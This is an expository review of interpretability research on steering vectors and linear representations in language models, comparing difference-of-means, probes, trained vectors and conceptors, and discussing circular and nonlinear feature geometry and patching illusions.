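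The difference of means and the linear probe detect concepts equally well, but the difference of means steers more than twice as well. This agrees with Marks and Tegmark's results on truth, although the vectors they compared may have had very different lengths, which could have affected their results. Here both vectors had length one, and each method was used at its own best strength. Using labelled texts to choose an autoencoder feature raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but slightly lowered the steering score. Researchers therefore can't use detection accuracy to predict which direction will steer best.

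The harmonic mean makes the average score of 0.239 hard to interpret. The average could reflect a small effect across most responses, or a quarter of responses earning about 1 point and the rest earning nothing. Raising the steering strength made every method worse at following instructions, and in the earlier layers it eventually made the concept less visible too. Some of the zeros must therefore come from damaged responses rather than from a vector that had too little effect. The difference of means scored higher in the earlier layer of each model, with 0.297 and 0.322, than in the later layers, with 0.178 and 0.158.

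The harmonic mean does guard against a worse problem, which is that a model could get full marks for the concept by answering every question with "Golden Gate Bridge" repeated. *RealControlBench* (2026) makes the same point in a mathematical treatment of steering that separates the target behavior from performance on the original task.

### Why a prompt can beat a fixed vector

Prompting did far better than the other methods, especially in the larger model, where it scored about 1.07. Wu and colleagues had a language model write a prompt for each concept, which they put before the instruction. Prompting is a hard baseline to beat here because Gemma's developers had trained the models to follow instructions.

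A prompt also has an advantage over a fixed vector because its effect on the activations can depend on the rest of the text. Suppose a natural mention of the Golden Gate Bridge requires a shift of (2, 0) in an answer about travel and (0, 2) in an answer about engineering. The best single vector for both is their average, (1, 1), which leaves half of the squared error in each case. A prompt can produce the right shift in each answer. *RealControlBench* gives conditions under which a fixed vector is flexible enough, and others under which a prompt does better.

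The gap between prompting and the difference of means is therefore weak evidence against linear representation. Even if a model stores a concept along a single direction, a good answer may require a different amount of that concept at each token.

### Reliability across inputs and behaviors

An average score can also hide inputs on which steering backfires. In 2024, Daniel Tan and colleagues reported that a vector for a single behavior could help on some inputs and push the model the wrong way on others. They also found that reliability depended heavily on the behavior, that some behaviors could not be steered at all, and that vectors often transferred poorly when the prompt changed.

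Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tried to predict these failures from the activations. Braun computed difference-of-means vectors for 36 behaviors in the 7-billion-parameter chat version of LLaMA-2, using questions with two possible answers, one of which matches the behavior. Two properties of the training data predicted how reliably a vector would steer.

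One is directional agreement, the average cosine between the difference within each pair, *dᵢ*, and the steering vector *v*:

agreement = (1/*n*) Σ cos(*dᵢ*, *v*).

Suppose the activation differences for one behavior are (4, 1) and (4, −1), and those for another are (10, 2) and (−2, −2). Both sets average (4, 0), so the two behaviors have the same steering vector. For the first behavior, each difference has a cosine of 0.97 with that vector. For the second, the cosines are 0.98 and −0.71, which average 0.14. For the second behavior, adding (4, 0) moves the activation from the (−2, −2) pair away from its counterpart, so we would expect steering to backfire on inputs like that one.

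The other predictor is how well the vector separates the two classes. A standard measure is the discriminability index, which divides the distance between the class means by the standard deviation within the classes. If projections onto the vector average 5 with the behavior and 1 without it, the index is 4 when the standard deviation is 1, and 1 when the standard deviation is 4. If the projections in each class are normally distributed, a cut-off at the midpoint classifies 98% of examples correctly in the first case and 69% in the second. Unlike agreement, separation doesn't depend on how the researcher pairs the texts.

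Both measures take little compute, and a researcher can calculate them before steering. Braun concludes that steering fails when a straight line poorly approximates a behavior's representation, which may be nonlinear. But agreement can also be low when the representation is linear. Marks and Tegmark's plain and negated statements can give opposite differences even if the model stores both truth and association linearly. Pairs that also differ in topic or wording will have low agreement for the same reason. A low value is a good reason to distrust a vector, but the cause may be the choice of texts rather than a nonlinear representation.

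Braun also computed vectors for the same behaviors from seven types of prompt. These vectors pointed in noticeably different directions but steered about equally well, and they tended to succeed and fail on the same behaviors. Success at steering therefore can't show which of them is the model's own direction. We would expect this from Belrose's theorem, because many vectors can have a positive effect on the same predictor.

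It is unclear how far the predictors generalize. Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Steering off Course* that studies of steering have mostly reported results on a few models; Braun used one. The two-option questions also measure a model's descriptions of itself. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) compared nine ways of extracting a vector in four open models. They applied each vector at the same strength while the model answered a questionnaire about risk-taking and while it performed a task that involved risk. Largely separate directions controlled the answers and the behavior, so a vector that works well on a questionnaire may have little effect on the model's behavior.

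### The form of an intervention and the estimate of its vector

When adding a difference of means fails, the vector may be wrong, or adding any fixed vector at that layer may be the wrong intervention. Hewitt's 2026 comparison *Distinguishing Forms from Estimators* separates the form of an intervention from its estimator. The form is what the intervention does to an activation, such as adding a fixed vector. The estimator is the procedure that produces the vector, such as subtracting two means or training by gradient descent.

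In AxBench's steering tests, the difference of means scored 0.239, the linear probe 0.098 and ReFT-r1 0.543. All three methods steer by adding a multiple of a unit vector, so the scores reflect how well each one chose the vector. At layer 10 of the 2-billion-parameter model, ReFT-r1 scored 0.633, not far below prompting at 0.698. The difference of means therefore fell short at that layer mostly because of how it estimated the vector, rather than because of the limits of adding one vector.

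The usual way to train a steering vector is to choose the *w* that makes a set of desired responses most probable when the model adds *w* to its activations:

maximize Σ log P(*yₜ* | earlier tokens, with *a* + *w* in place of *a*),

where *yₜ* is the *t*-th token of a desired response. The model's own weights stay fixed. Hewitt cites *Distinguishing Forms from Estimators*, along with two earlier papers, as evidence that such vectors steer better than differences of means, preserve the quality of the text and have fewer unwanted side effects on other behaviors. Hewitt accepts that there is something to the intuition that a difference of means is a natural choice, but thinks it performs poorly next to what training can achieve.

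The supervised steering vector in AxBench is trained on exactly this objective, yet it came last, at 0.026. One reason may be that the benchmark rescales every vector, while training had given this one a particular length. During training, ReFT-r1 projects each token's activation onto *w*, averages the largest few projections, and uses that average as the strength with which to add *w*, so *w* must detect the concept as well as produce it. Wu and colleagues suggest that learning the two tasks jointly may be the key to further progress.

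Later studies separate more of these choices. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) studies vectors added only while the model reads the prompt, and treats their form, training objective, location and strength as separate decisions. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) compares vectors from probes and differences of means with a control vector optimized directly for its effect. If the optimized vector works and the difference of means doesn't, the problem is how the researcher estimated the direction. If the optimized vector also fails, adding a single vector at that location may be too limited, although poor optimization could also explain the failure.

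A researcher can also keep the direction and change the form. ZhiW (2026), in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”*, analyzes a case in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra edited the weights of a small Qwen model to improve its math. The small model often got stuck repeating itself. Astra wrote short pairs of texts with and without repetition, built a direction from them, and changed the weights in a way that amounts to

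*a*′ = *a* + (*s* · *a*)*u*.

Here *u* is the fixed direction, and the vector *s* determines how far to push each activation along it. Setting *s* = −*u* gives ordinary directional ablation. ZhiW and coauthors kept *u* and trained *s*, which improved the model's math further. They also found that Astra's short synthetic texts gave a substantially more effective direction than the small model's own answers. This second difference comes from how the direction is estimated, not from the form of the intervention.

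A trained vector can score higher at steering without being closer to the direction the model uses for the concept, since gradient descent can settle on any vector that produces the desired output. The difference of means may well better reflect how the model's activations differ between the two sets of texts, even where it is less effective for steering.

### What counts as a win

The definition of success can also decide which method looks best. Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Conceptors for Semantic Steering*, steer with a matrix called a conceptor instead of a vector. They pool activations from both ends of a concept, such as positive and negative sentiment, and find the principal directions of the pooled set. The conceptor then multiplies an activation's component along each direction by

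*σ*/(*σ* + *t*),

where *σ* is the average squared projection along that direction and *t* is a threshold that the researcher sets. With *t* = 1, a direction with *σ* = 9 keeps 90% of its component, and one with *σ* = 1/9 keeps only 10%. The model then continues from the filtered activation or from a blend of the filtered and original ones.

The table shows how often steering the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 beat the unsteered model on sentiment, according to a separate classifier.

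| Method | Positive prompts | Negative prompts | All prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive mean minus negative mean | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.40 |
| Negative mean minus positive mean | 0.21 | 0.72 | 0.48 |
| Conceptor | 0.76 | 0.48 | 0.62 |

The opposite pattern in the second row makes sense only if a win on a negative prompt means a more negative response. The score of 0.16 therefore means that the vector for positive sentiment rarely made responses to negative prompts more negative, which is what most people would want from it. It failed to strengthen whichever sentiment the prompt already had, but no vector added with a fixed sign can do that, however accurately it represents sentiment. Pushing each activation further from the midpoint along the same direction might work, so the result gives little reason to think that sentiment needs more than one dimension. The conceptor is also less balanced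 than Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues suggest, since its score of 0.48 on negative prompts is about what chance would give.

In their main comparison, the vector they call DiffMean is the average over both ends of the concept minus the average over random sentences. Averaging over both ends cancels sentiment itself and probably leaves something like the direction for emotionally charged words that Tigges and colleagues found. On 500 new prompts, the conceptor scored 0.68 to this baseline's 0.56 in the smaller Gemma model and 0.72 to 0.56 in the larger one. Neither result measures how the conceptor compares with an ordinary difference of means.

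Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues also counted the settings that produced degenerate text, meaning responses that averaged more than twice the normal length. These responses were usually repetitive. This happened in 30% of settings for their DiffMean baseline and 13% for the blended conceptor. When the conceptor replaced the activation completely, it happened in 38%, so the gentler blending probably matters at least as much as using a matrix.

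### Vectors from single neurons

All of these methods compute a vector from outside the model, but the model's weights also contain vectors. Each neuron in a multilayer perceptron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, multiplied by how strongly the neuron fires. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested these vectors as detectors and steering vectors in open models, as part of Anthropic's Fellows program. They chose neurons by what makes them fire and what they contribute to the output, with help from a Claude agent or a simple similarity search. This selection requires no labelled examples or training.

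The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They were about as good as trained methods at steering. Researchers have often avoided single neurons because many fire on several unrelated kinds of text. In a companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), Shone and Dunlap looked at what neurons output rather than what makes them fire. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B, for example, adds the name "John" both in text about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in questions about who wrote the fourth Gospel.

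A neuron's vector is in one respect better evidence about representation than a difference of means, because we know the model writes along it whenever the neuron fires. But many neurons can contribute to one concept, so the model may store the concept along a combination of their vectors. Vectors from single neurons and vectors from training steer about equally well, so we can't tell from steering scores which of them, if either, matches that combination.

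## Concepts encoded in more than one dimension or along curves

A single direction is a natural way to represent sentiment, truth or refusal, because each has two opposing values. The days of the week form a cycle of seven, and Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that language models represent them in a circle, which requires two dimensions.

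### Days and months in circles

Engels and colleagues found the circles without searching for days in particular. They took sparse autoencoders for GPT-2 and Mistral 7B and grouped the autoencoder directions that had high cosine similarity. A sparse autoencoder is trained to use few directions at a time, so it tends to cover a circle with many similar directions, which end up in the same group. The researchers then rebuilt the activations from each group alone and plotted the result. In both models, the plot for one group had the days in calendar order around a circle, and the plot for another had the months.

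A circular plot doesn't prove that a concept needs two dimensions. Engels and colleagues call a feature irreducible only if no rotation splits it into parts that vary independently, as latitude and longitude might, or into parts that are never active together, as with breeds of dog. Out of 1,000 groups in GPT-2, the circles for days of the week, months, and years of the twentieth century ranked 9th, 28th and 15th on a combined measure of irreducibility. Engels and colleagues found few other interpretable groups, and they don't know whether such features are rare or their method misses them.

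"Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear" tested whether models use the circles that represent days and months by asking Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B questions such as which day is two days from Monday. Llama answered 29 of 49 questions about days and 143 of 144 about months correctly. The paper then moved the activation at the day's token to another day's position on the circle and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. GPT-2 also has the circles but gets most of the questions wrong, so a model can have a circle without being able to do arithmetic with it.

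Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama-3.1-8B works out "six months after August" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converting 14 to February, rather than by rotating halfway around a circle of months. When they copied part of the layer-18 activation from the prompt "6+8=" into a question about months, the model gave the month matching the sum about as often as it normally answers such questions correctly. When they copied from a months question into an addition prompt, the model produced 14, or sometimes 114. In this layer, 28 neurons do most of the addition for numbers, months, days and hours, and removing them lowered accuracy on plain addition from 95% to 24%.

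The intervention by Engels and colleagues therefore shows that models get the starting day from the circle, but it doesn't show that they calculate by rotating the circle. The addition doesn't reduce to single directions either, because Llama represents the sum by its position in cycles of several lengths, including 2, 5 and 10, and each cycle longer than 2 needs two dimensions.

### Difference of means on a circle

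Suppose the days of the week lie on a unit circle, with Monday at (1, 0) and each later day a seventh of a turn counterclockwise from the one before. Tuesday is then at (0.62, 0.78), Wednesday at (−0.22, 0.97), Thursday at (−0.90, 0.43), Friday at (−0.90, −0.43), Saturday at (−0.22, −0.97) and Sunday at (0.62, −0.78).

The circle is still linearly readable, because each of its two coordinates is a projection, or weighted sum, of the activation. One projection is enough to detect a single day. For example, the first coordinate is 1 for Monday and at most 0.62 for any other day, so a cut-off at 0.8 picks out Monday. The difference between Monday's mean and the mean of the other six days also points along the first coordinate's axis.

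For two individual days, the difference of means is a chord, the straight line between two points on a circle. Monday minus Thursday is (1.90, −0.43). Adding the full difference to Thursday gives Monday, but adding half gives (0.05, 0.22), which is near the center and far from the points for all seven days. The point halfway along the arc is (0.22, 0.97), between Tuesday and Wednesday.

The vector also doesn't represent "three days earlier". Adding it to Monday gives (2.90, −0.43), well outside the circle, while Friday, three days before Monday, is on the opposite side. A rotation moves every day back by three. Rotation is linear, since it multiplies the activation by a matrix, but adding a single vector can't do the same for every day.

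### Steering along the curve

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) averaged the layer 28 activations of Llama-3.1-8B for each possible answer to questions about days, months, letters and ages, and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They then moved the activation from one average to another, either along the curve or, as in difference-of-means steering, in a straight line. The model's answer passed through the intermediate values in order when the activation followed the curve. On the straight line, probability jumped between values that aren't neighbors, and near the middle unrelated tokens sometimes became more likely than any of the values.

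The table gives the total distance of the steered outputs from a second curve, fitted to the model's ordinary answer probabilities. The last two columns give the correlation between distances in activation space and distances along that output curve.

| Concept | Output distance, curve | Output distance, straight line | Correlation, curve | Correlation, straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
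| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 0.999 | 0.36 |

On average, steering along the curve kept the outputs about 2.8 times closer to ordinary ones than steering along a straight line did. But both paths start and end at the same activations, so the curve has no advantage for a researcher who only wants to change Thursday to Monday. Steering along the curve also requires the average activations for all the values in between, in the right order.

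For days of the week, the points between days on the circle may not mean anything. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, moved activations around the circle at layer 2 of the same model. The output changed in seven steps, hardly changing near each day and changing quickly between days. Steering at layer 28 gave smoother changes, so the smooth transitions that Wurgaft and colleagues found may come partly from intervening close to the output.

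Gupta and colleagues then looked for something the gaps could represent, such as the time of day. Engels and colleagues had found that "very early on Monday" moves the activation toward Sunday. But the shift was at most about 6 degrees, while neighboring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart, and irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" caused similar shifts. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted train departure time by at most about a minute, whereas adding a vector of the same length outside the circle's plane changed it by one to two hours.

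When a sentence was uncertain between two days, as in "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the activation moved from one day's position toward the center of the circle rather than into the gap between the days. It moved by 21–27% when the two days were equally likely. This resembles Olah's account of intensity, with the direction from the center representing the day and the length representing confidence. The circle could then be seen as seven ordinary directions that share a plane. But days are discrete, and Gupta and colleagues caution that continuous concepts, such as color, may behave differently.

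Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, studied a continuous quantity, the mean of a normal distribution. They gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from the distribution, and after about 100 numbers the model's predictions matched it. When they varied the mean from 300 to 700 and kept the standard deviation at 100, the activations traced a curve. Adding half the difference between the mean activations for 300 and 700 moved the predicted mean toward 500 but made the predictions much too spread out. Moving the activations along the curve instead kept the spread close to 100.

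Linear classifiers could still identify the mean, distinguishing nine values with an accuracy of 0.87 in the first layer and 0.99 in the last. However, Sarfati and colleagues also tested a probe trained to distinguish means of 300 and 350. It performed worse on means further from those values, so no single direction worked well over the whole range.

The task itself does not require a curve. For a normal distribution with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, the log-odds between two numbers *x* and *y* are

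log [P(*x*) / P(*y*)] = (*x* − *y*)(2*μ* − *x* − *y*) / (2*σ*²),

which changes linearly with *μ*. The output step turns activations into log-odds linearly, so a model could in principle keep these activations on a straight line, and the midpoint would then have exactly the right spread. The curve may come from how this model approximates the probabilities, or from the rescaling of activations just before the output step.

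Sarfati and colleagues also tried to predict the activation for any mean and spread by adding their separate effects, but this failed. The failure is weaker evidence against linearity than it seems, because adding the effects would fail even if all the activations lay in a flat plane. The formula divides the effect of the mean by *σ*², so raising the mean by 100 changes the log-odds four times as much when *σ* is 50 as when it is 100.

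### Positions stored by size

All of these curves lie in subspaces that researchers can locate and edit. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) found a case in which concepts have no separate subspaces. They trained recurrent networks to repeat up to nine random symbols, so the networks had to store the whole sequence in a single vector.

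The smallest networks stored sequences in a way similar to decimal notation. We can store the digits 3, 7 and 2 in one number by writing 3 + 0.7 + 0.02 = 3.72, which uses the same number line for every position but makes each later digit ten times smaller. The networks did this with vectors, using a gate that gradually closed as the sequence went on, so each symbol entered the state at a smaller scale than the one before. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation because reading a later symbol requires peeling off the earlier ones.

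In the decimal example, difference of means works for steering the second digit but not for reading it. The average of numbers whose second digit is 4 minus the average of those whose second digit is 7 is −0.3, and adding this to 3.72 gives 3.42. But the size of a number doesn't reveal its second digit, since 4.12 is larger than 3.72 but has a smaller second digit. Adding −3 would change the first digit instead, so the direction alone doesn't determine which digit changes. Hewitt's vector, which steers a transformer toward a different task at each of four lengths, is an artificial example of the same dependence on length.

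Csordás and colleagues tested each possible scheme by using it to replace symbols in the stored sequence. The table shows how often the network then produced the intended sequence.

| Numbers in the state vector | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A subspace for each position | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| A subspace for each pair of neighboring symbols | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
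| Onion | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

The search for subspaces succeeded in a small control network that did not receive its own previous outputs as input, so small size alone does not explain the zeros. The zeros are therefore a good counterexample to the claim that neural networks represent all concepts as directions.

Csordás and colleagues' finding that small recurrent networks can store several features along the same line is weak evidence about transformers. The larger recurrent networks they tested had linear subspaces, and even those were small compared with a language model. A transformer also keeps a separate activation for every token and can attend to earlier ones, so it has less need to pack a sequence into one vector. However, language models seem to represent far more features than they have dimensions, so they might also benefit from storing several features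 along the same line. The result may matter more for state-space models, a newer recurrent design that Csordás and colleagues had in mind when they chose their networks.

### Ordinary concepts and hierarchies

Even concepts with two poles may vary in more ways than one direction captures. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues, in their work on the geometry of conceptors, found the 20 main directions of variation in texts about some topics, then measured how much of the difference of means for a topic they had left out these directions captured. In the middle layers of five models, the directions captured 43–96% of it for sentiment and 30–74% for political stance. In the final layers, they captured 14.5 to 56.2 percentage points more than the difference of means from the other topics did. We would expect 20 directions to capture more than one does, and the researchers warn that some of the 20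 may reflect topic or wording. But for sentiment and political leaning, the directions captured more than the same number of directions from neutral texts on the same topics did.

Nested categories are harder to capture with a single contrast. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) studied chains such as Osaka, Japan, Eastern Asia and Asia. For each level and subject area, they used a matrix to approximate how the model maps a member to its category, then inverted the matrix to get a direction for each category. This let them train on places in Europe, the Americas and Oceania, and test on places in Asia and Africa.

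In Llama-3.1-8B, these directions identified the right category in 52–93% of cases, depending on the subject area, compared with 29–47% for directions made by averaging the activations of a category's members. Sakata and colleagues also steered the model by subtracting one category's direction and adding another's. This made the new category more likely than the old one in 35–67% of cases with these directions and 5–42% with the averages. The difference between two averages is close to an ordinary difference-of-means vector.

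The information about hierarchies occupied about 150–250 of the several thousand dimensions in each model. The subspaces differed between subject areas, such as places and organisms, although the categories were arranged similarly within each. A direction for "belongs to a broader category" computed from places would therefore probably not work for animals.

Xiong (2026), in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, represents simple attributes as directions and builds categories from them. Each attribute has a direction and a threshold, and an object has the attribute if its projection onto that direction exceeds the threshold. A category is the region where several attributes hold at once. For example, birds might be the things that fly, have feathers and lay eggs, and adding "hunts" narrows the region to birds of prey. The categories form a lattice, so any two have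 a largest shared subcategory and a smallest category that contains both.

A single direction can poorly represent a concept that depends on two features at once. Suppose the first coordinate of an activation measures feathers and the second measures hunting, and the activation represents a bird of prey only when both are positive. A typical eagle at (1, 1) and a very feathery bird that doesn't hunt, at (3, −1), have the same projection onto the direction (1, 1), so no threshold along that direction separates them.

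Any table of objects and attributes produces a lattice, even one made with random directions, so Xiong's proof that attributes with directions and thresholds produce one doesn't show that the lattice matches real categories. Xiong tested for that match on five parts of WordNet, a database of word meanings, and reports that the models' vectors encode such structure. GPT-4o supplied the attributes, so the test also depends on their accuracy.

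### From directions to subspaces

Defenders of the hypothesis can accept almost all of this. Engels and colleagues themselves say that their circles are linear in the sense that each lies in a small linear subspace. They propose that an activation is a sum

*V*₁*f*₁ + *V*₂*f*₂ + …,

where each *f* is a short list of numbers describing one feature, such as a position on the circle of days, and each matrix *V* places that list in its own subspace. The subspaces are nearly at right angles to one another. If every list has one number, this is the original hypothesis. The two-dimensional account of truth and the cones of refusal directions need no such widening, because sums of ordinary directions can produce both.

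The wider hypothesis is difficult to refute unless its defenders limit the size of the subspaces, because the whole activation space is itself a linear subspace and every concept fits inside it. Sakata and colleagues found 150–250 dimensions for hierarchies, which is a lot for a single feature, although they could contain many smaller ones. A testable version should say that the subspace is small and stays the same in different contexts, and that features combine by addition.

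Gupta and colleagues' experiment on ordinary web text is a good test of the last two conditions. They took passages ending in the name of a day and replaced that day with each of the other six. From passage to passage, the whole circle shifted and sometimes changed size, but it mostly did not rotate. After they subtracted the average of the seven versions of each passage, the spread of activations for the same day fell from 0.65 to 0.23 times the circle's radius. Contrast pairs that differ only in the day also cancel this shift, so a difference of means between two days should be fairly stable across contexts.

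If the circle of days had rotated from one passage to the next, the directions for the days would have depended on context, and a fixed subspace with a fixed meaning could not have described them. Onion representations in a large transformer would also count against the wider hypothesis, because they put different concepts in the same subspace and distinguish them only by magnitude. The truth probe that reversed during the conversations Lampinen and colleagues studied may be a counterexample, but only if no other small subspace tracks truth throughout.

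## What a successful intervention proves about a direction

Changing an activation along a proposed line or plane and seeing the expected change in the output doesn't by itself show that the model represents the concept there. Researchers infer single directions, cones and circles from this same kind of evidence. Braun's vectors from seven types of prompt steered the model about equally well but pointed in noticeably different directions, so they can't all be the direction that the model uses.

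### Control handles and causal variables

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, distinguish a control handle, which is a vector that reliably changes a behavior, from a causal variable, which is an internal quantity that carries the concept as the model computes its output. A driver can slow a car by cutting off the fuel, but the fuel line doesn't represent the car's speed. A steering vector may likewise be a control handle without being a causal variable. It may mix several concepts, be one of many vectors with the same effect, or work through a shortcut that the model's ordinary computation doesn't take.

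To sort claims by the evidence they need, Joshi and colleagues use the statistician Judea Pearl's three levels of causal question. For refusal, these are:

- Association: the activation predicts whether the model will refuse.
- Intervention: changing the activation changes how often the model refuses the tested prompts.
- Counterfactual: for one particular harmful request that the model carried out, a given change to the activation would have made it refuse.

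Evidence at one level doesn't establish a claim at the next. Joshi and colleagues checked 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and found that readers could take roughly half of them as stronger than the methods support. They attribute this to the field's unsettled vocabulary rather than unreliable findings, and the count itself depends on how one reads verbs such as "encodes".

The third level is probably less of an obstacle here than in medicine, because a researcher can run a model on the same prompt with and without a change, while a doctor can't give the same patient both the drug and the placebo on the same day. It is harder to know which change to the activation alters only the concept.

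Some researchers doubt that the distinction matters. Neel Nanda and colleagues argued in 2025 that practical success on well-chosen tasks should decide whether interpretability is making progress, and for many tasks it is enough that a direction changes the model's behavior as intended. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on one task is weak evidence of success on the next unless it rules out mechanisms that would work on the first and fail on the second. This seems right for safety, because someone who monitors a model for deception needs the direction to keep tracking deception in untested situations.

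### Acting through a dormant pathway

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how patching can succeed along a direction that the model doesn't use. Their smallest example is a network that takes a number *x*, computes three hidden numbers, and adds them up with fixed weights:

*h* = (*x*, 0, *x*), *y* = 0·*h*₁ + 2·*h*₂ + 1·*h*₃ = *x*.

The network copies its input to its output using only the third hidden number. The first hidden number carries the same information but is disconnected, meaning that it has no effect on the output. The second is dormant, meaning that it could change the output but is always zero.

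Suppose we run the network on the input 1, which gives the hidden numbers (1, 0, 1), and patch in values from a run on the input 5, which gives (5, 0, 5). Patching the third number produces (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as it should. Now patch along the unit vector *u* = (1/√2, 1/√2, 0) instead, which combines the disconnected and dormant numbers:

1. The projections onto *u* are 5/√2 for the source and 1/√2 for the target, a difference of 4/√2.
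2. Adding 4/√2 times *u* to the target adds (2, 2, 0), which gives (3, 2, 1).
3. The output is 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5.

The patch has exactly the same effect as patching the third number. Its information comes from the first number, which the rest of the network doesn't use, and its influence on the output comes from the second, which normally carries no information. No input to this network produces a hidden state like (3, 2, 1), even though patching seems cautious because the new projection comes from a real input.

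The difference of means is less vulnerable to this problem than a trained direction. For inputs of 5 and 1, it is (4, 0, 4). Its component along the dormant number is zero because activations never vary in that direction, so their averages can't differ there. However, half of its squared length lies along the disconnected number, which the network doesn't use. Distributed alignment search has no protection against dormant directions, because it selects any direction that changes the output.

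Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small, using sentences that introduce two people, such as Mary and John, and end partway through, as in "John gave a bottle of milk to". The model should continue with "Mary". According to earlier work on this task, attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write a signal about whether the repeated name came first or second, and later heads use it to copy the other name. The multilayer perceptron in layer 8 sits between the two groups of heads but contributes almost nothing.

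They used distributed alignment search to train one direction in the perceptron's hidden neurons and another in the residual stream. They then patched each direction between sentences that differed only in the order of the names. The table shows how much each patch reduced the difference between the model's scores for the right and wrong names. At 0% the difference is unchanged, and above 100% the wrong name scores higher on average.

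| Location | Whole activation | Trained direction | Trained direction without its disconnected part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron in layer 8 | −8% | 46.7% | 13.5% |
| Residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 140.7% | 127.5% |

In the perceptron, replacing one dimension has a large effect while replacing all 3,072 has almost none. This makes sense only if the rest of the activation normally cancels the chosen dimension's effect. The perceptron's output matrix also turns 3,072 numbers into 768, so at least three-quarters of the dimensions are disconnected, meaning they can't affect anything downstream. In the residual stream, the trained direction behaves much more like a real variable, and Makelov and colleagues think patching there is less prone to the illusion. Most difference-of-means directions that researchers study come from the residual stream.

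The same mechanism could explain why, as other researchers had found, a small change to one layer's weights can replace a fact even when the fact doesn't seem to be stored in that layer. Makelov and colleagues show that such an edit is approximately equivalent to a patch along one direction, so it too can work by activating a dormant pathway.

### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) defend distributed alignment search, which several of them had developed. They object to the word "illusion", arguing that activations naturally vary in directions that later layers ignore. Even a faithful representation will therefore usually have a disconnected part, and they see finding one as simply a discovery about the network's geometry.

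They make the point with Makelov and colleagues' own network, where the faithful direction is (0, 0, 1), the third hidden number. Removing the part that can't affect the output leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). By their calculation, patching with this remainder gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the check would reject the direction that everyone agrees is faithful.

The calculation depends on leaving the remainder at its reduced length. If we rescale it to length one, as patching along a line requires, the patch adds (0, 1.6, 0.8) and the output is 5 after all. But the illusory direction then passes the check too. With a single output, the connected part of every direction lies along the same line, (0, 2, 1), so the network is too small for the check to tell good directions from bad ones. Makelov and colleagues say the labels are somewhat artificial in this example, since rotating the hidden layer gives the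 illusory direction the role of the faithful one. They argue that in a real transformer, such a rotation would have to mix the activations of separate components.

The other objections concern the experiments. Patching along the trained direction in the perceptron flipped only 4.2% of GPT-2's answers. Wu and colleagues often see rates around 85% in their own experiments, and they read 4.2% as a failure to find anything. They also point out that a percentage reduction can mislead, since moving a probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 halves the model's preference without changing its answer. That is true in principle, but on this task GPT-2 normally gives the right name about 33 times the probability of the wrong one, and a 46.7% reduction in the logit difference lowers that ratio to roughly 6. Similar reductions from several components together could easily flip the answer. Their criticism of the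 experiment on facts is stronger, because Makelov and colleagues trained each direction there on a single pair of facts, and a direction trained to produce only one known answer will probably overfit.

The two groups disagree more about terminology than about GPT-2. When Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment on names, their direction flipped about 70% of answers in the residual stream and 4% in the perceptron, so both groups locate the information in the same place. Under either terminology, it is useful to compare the effect of patching one direction with the effect of patching the entire component that contains it. If patching the direction has a much larger effect, the patch has probably created a signal that the component doesn't normally produce.

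### Edits that work almost anywhere

The danger is greater when researchers use successful edits to decide where a model stores a concept. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) examines a well-known case, inference-time intervention, which Kenneth Li and colleagues introduced to make models more truthful. The method trains a probe on the output of every attention head, selects the heads whose probes best separate true answers from false ones, and adds a scaled difference of means at those heads.

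Wang and Veitch applied the intervention to 16 of the 1,024 heads in Alpaca-7B, a fine-tuned version of the first LLaMA. They tested it on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people often get wrong because of popular misconceptions, and scored the answers for truth and informativeness. As a control, they edited 16 random heads, repeating the draw 16 times. Editing the selected heads gave much better scores (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), and editing random heads often had no visible effect on truthfulness.

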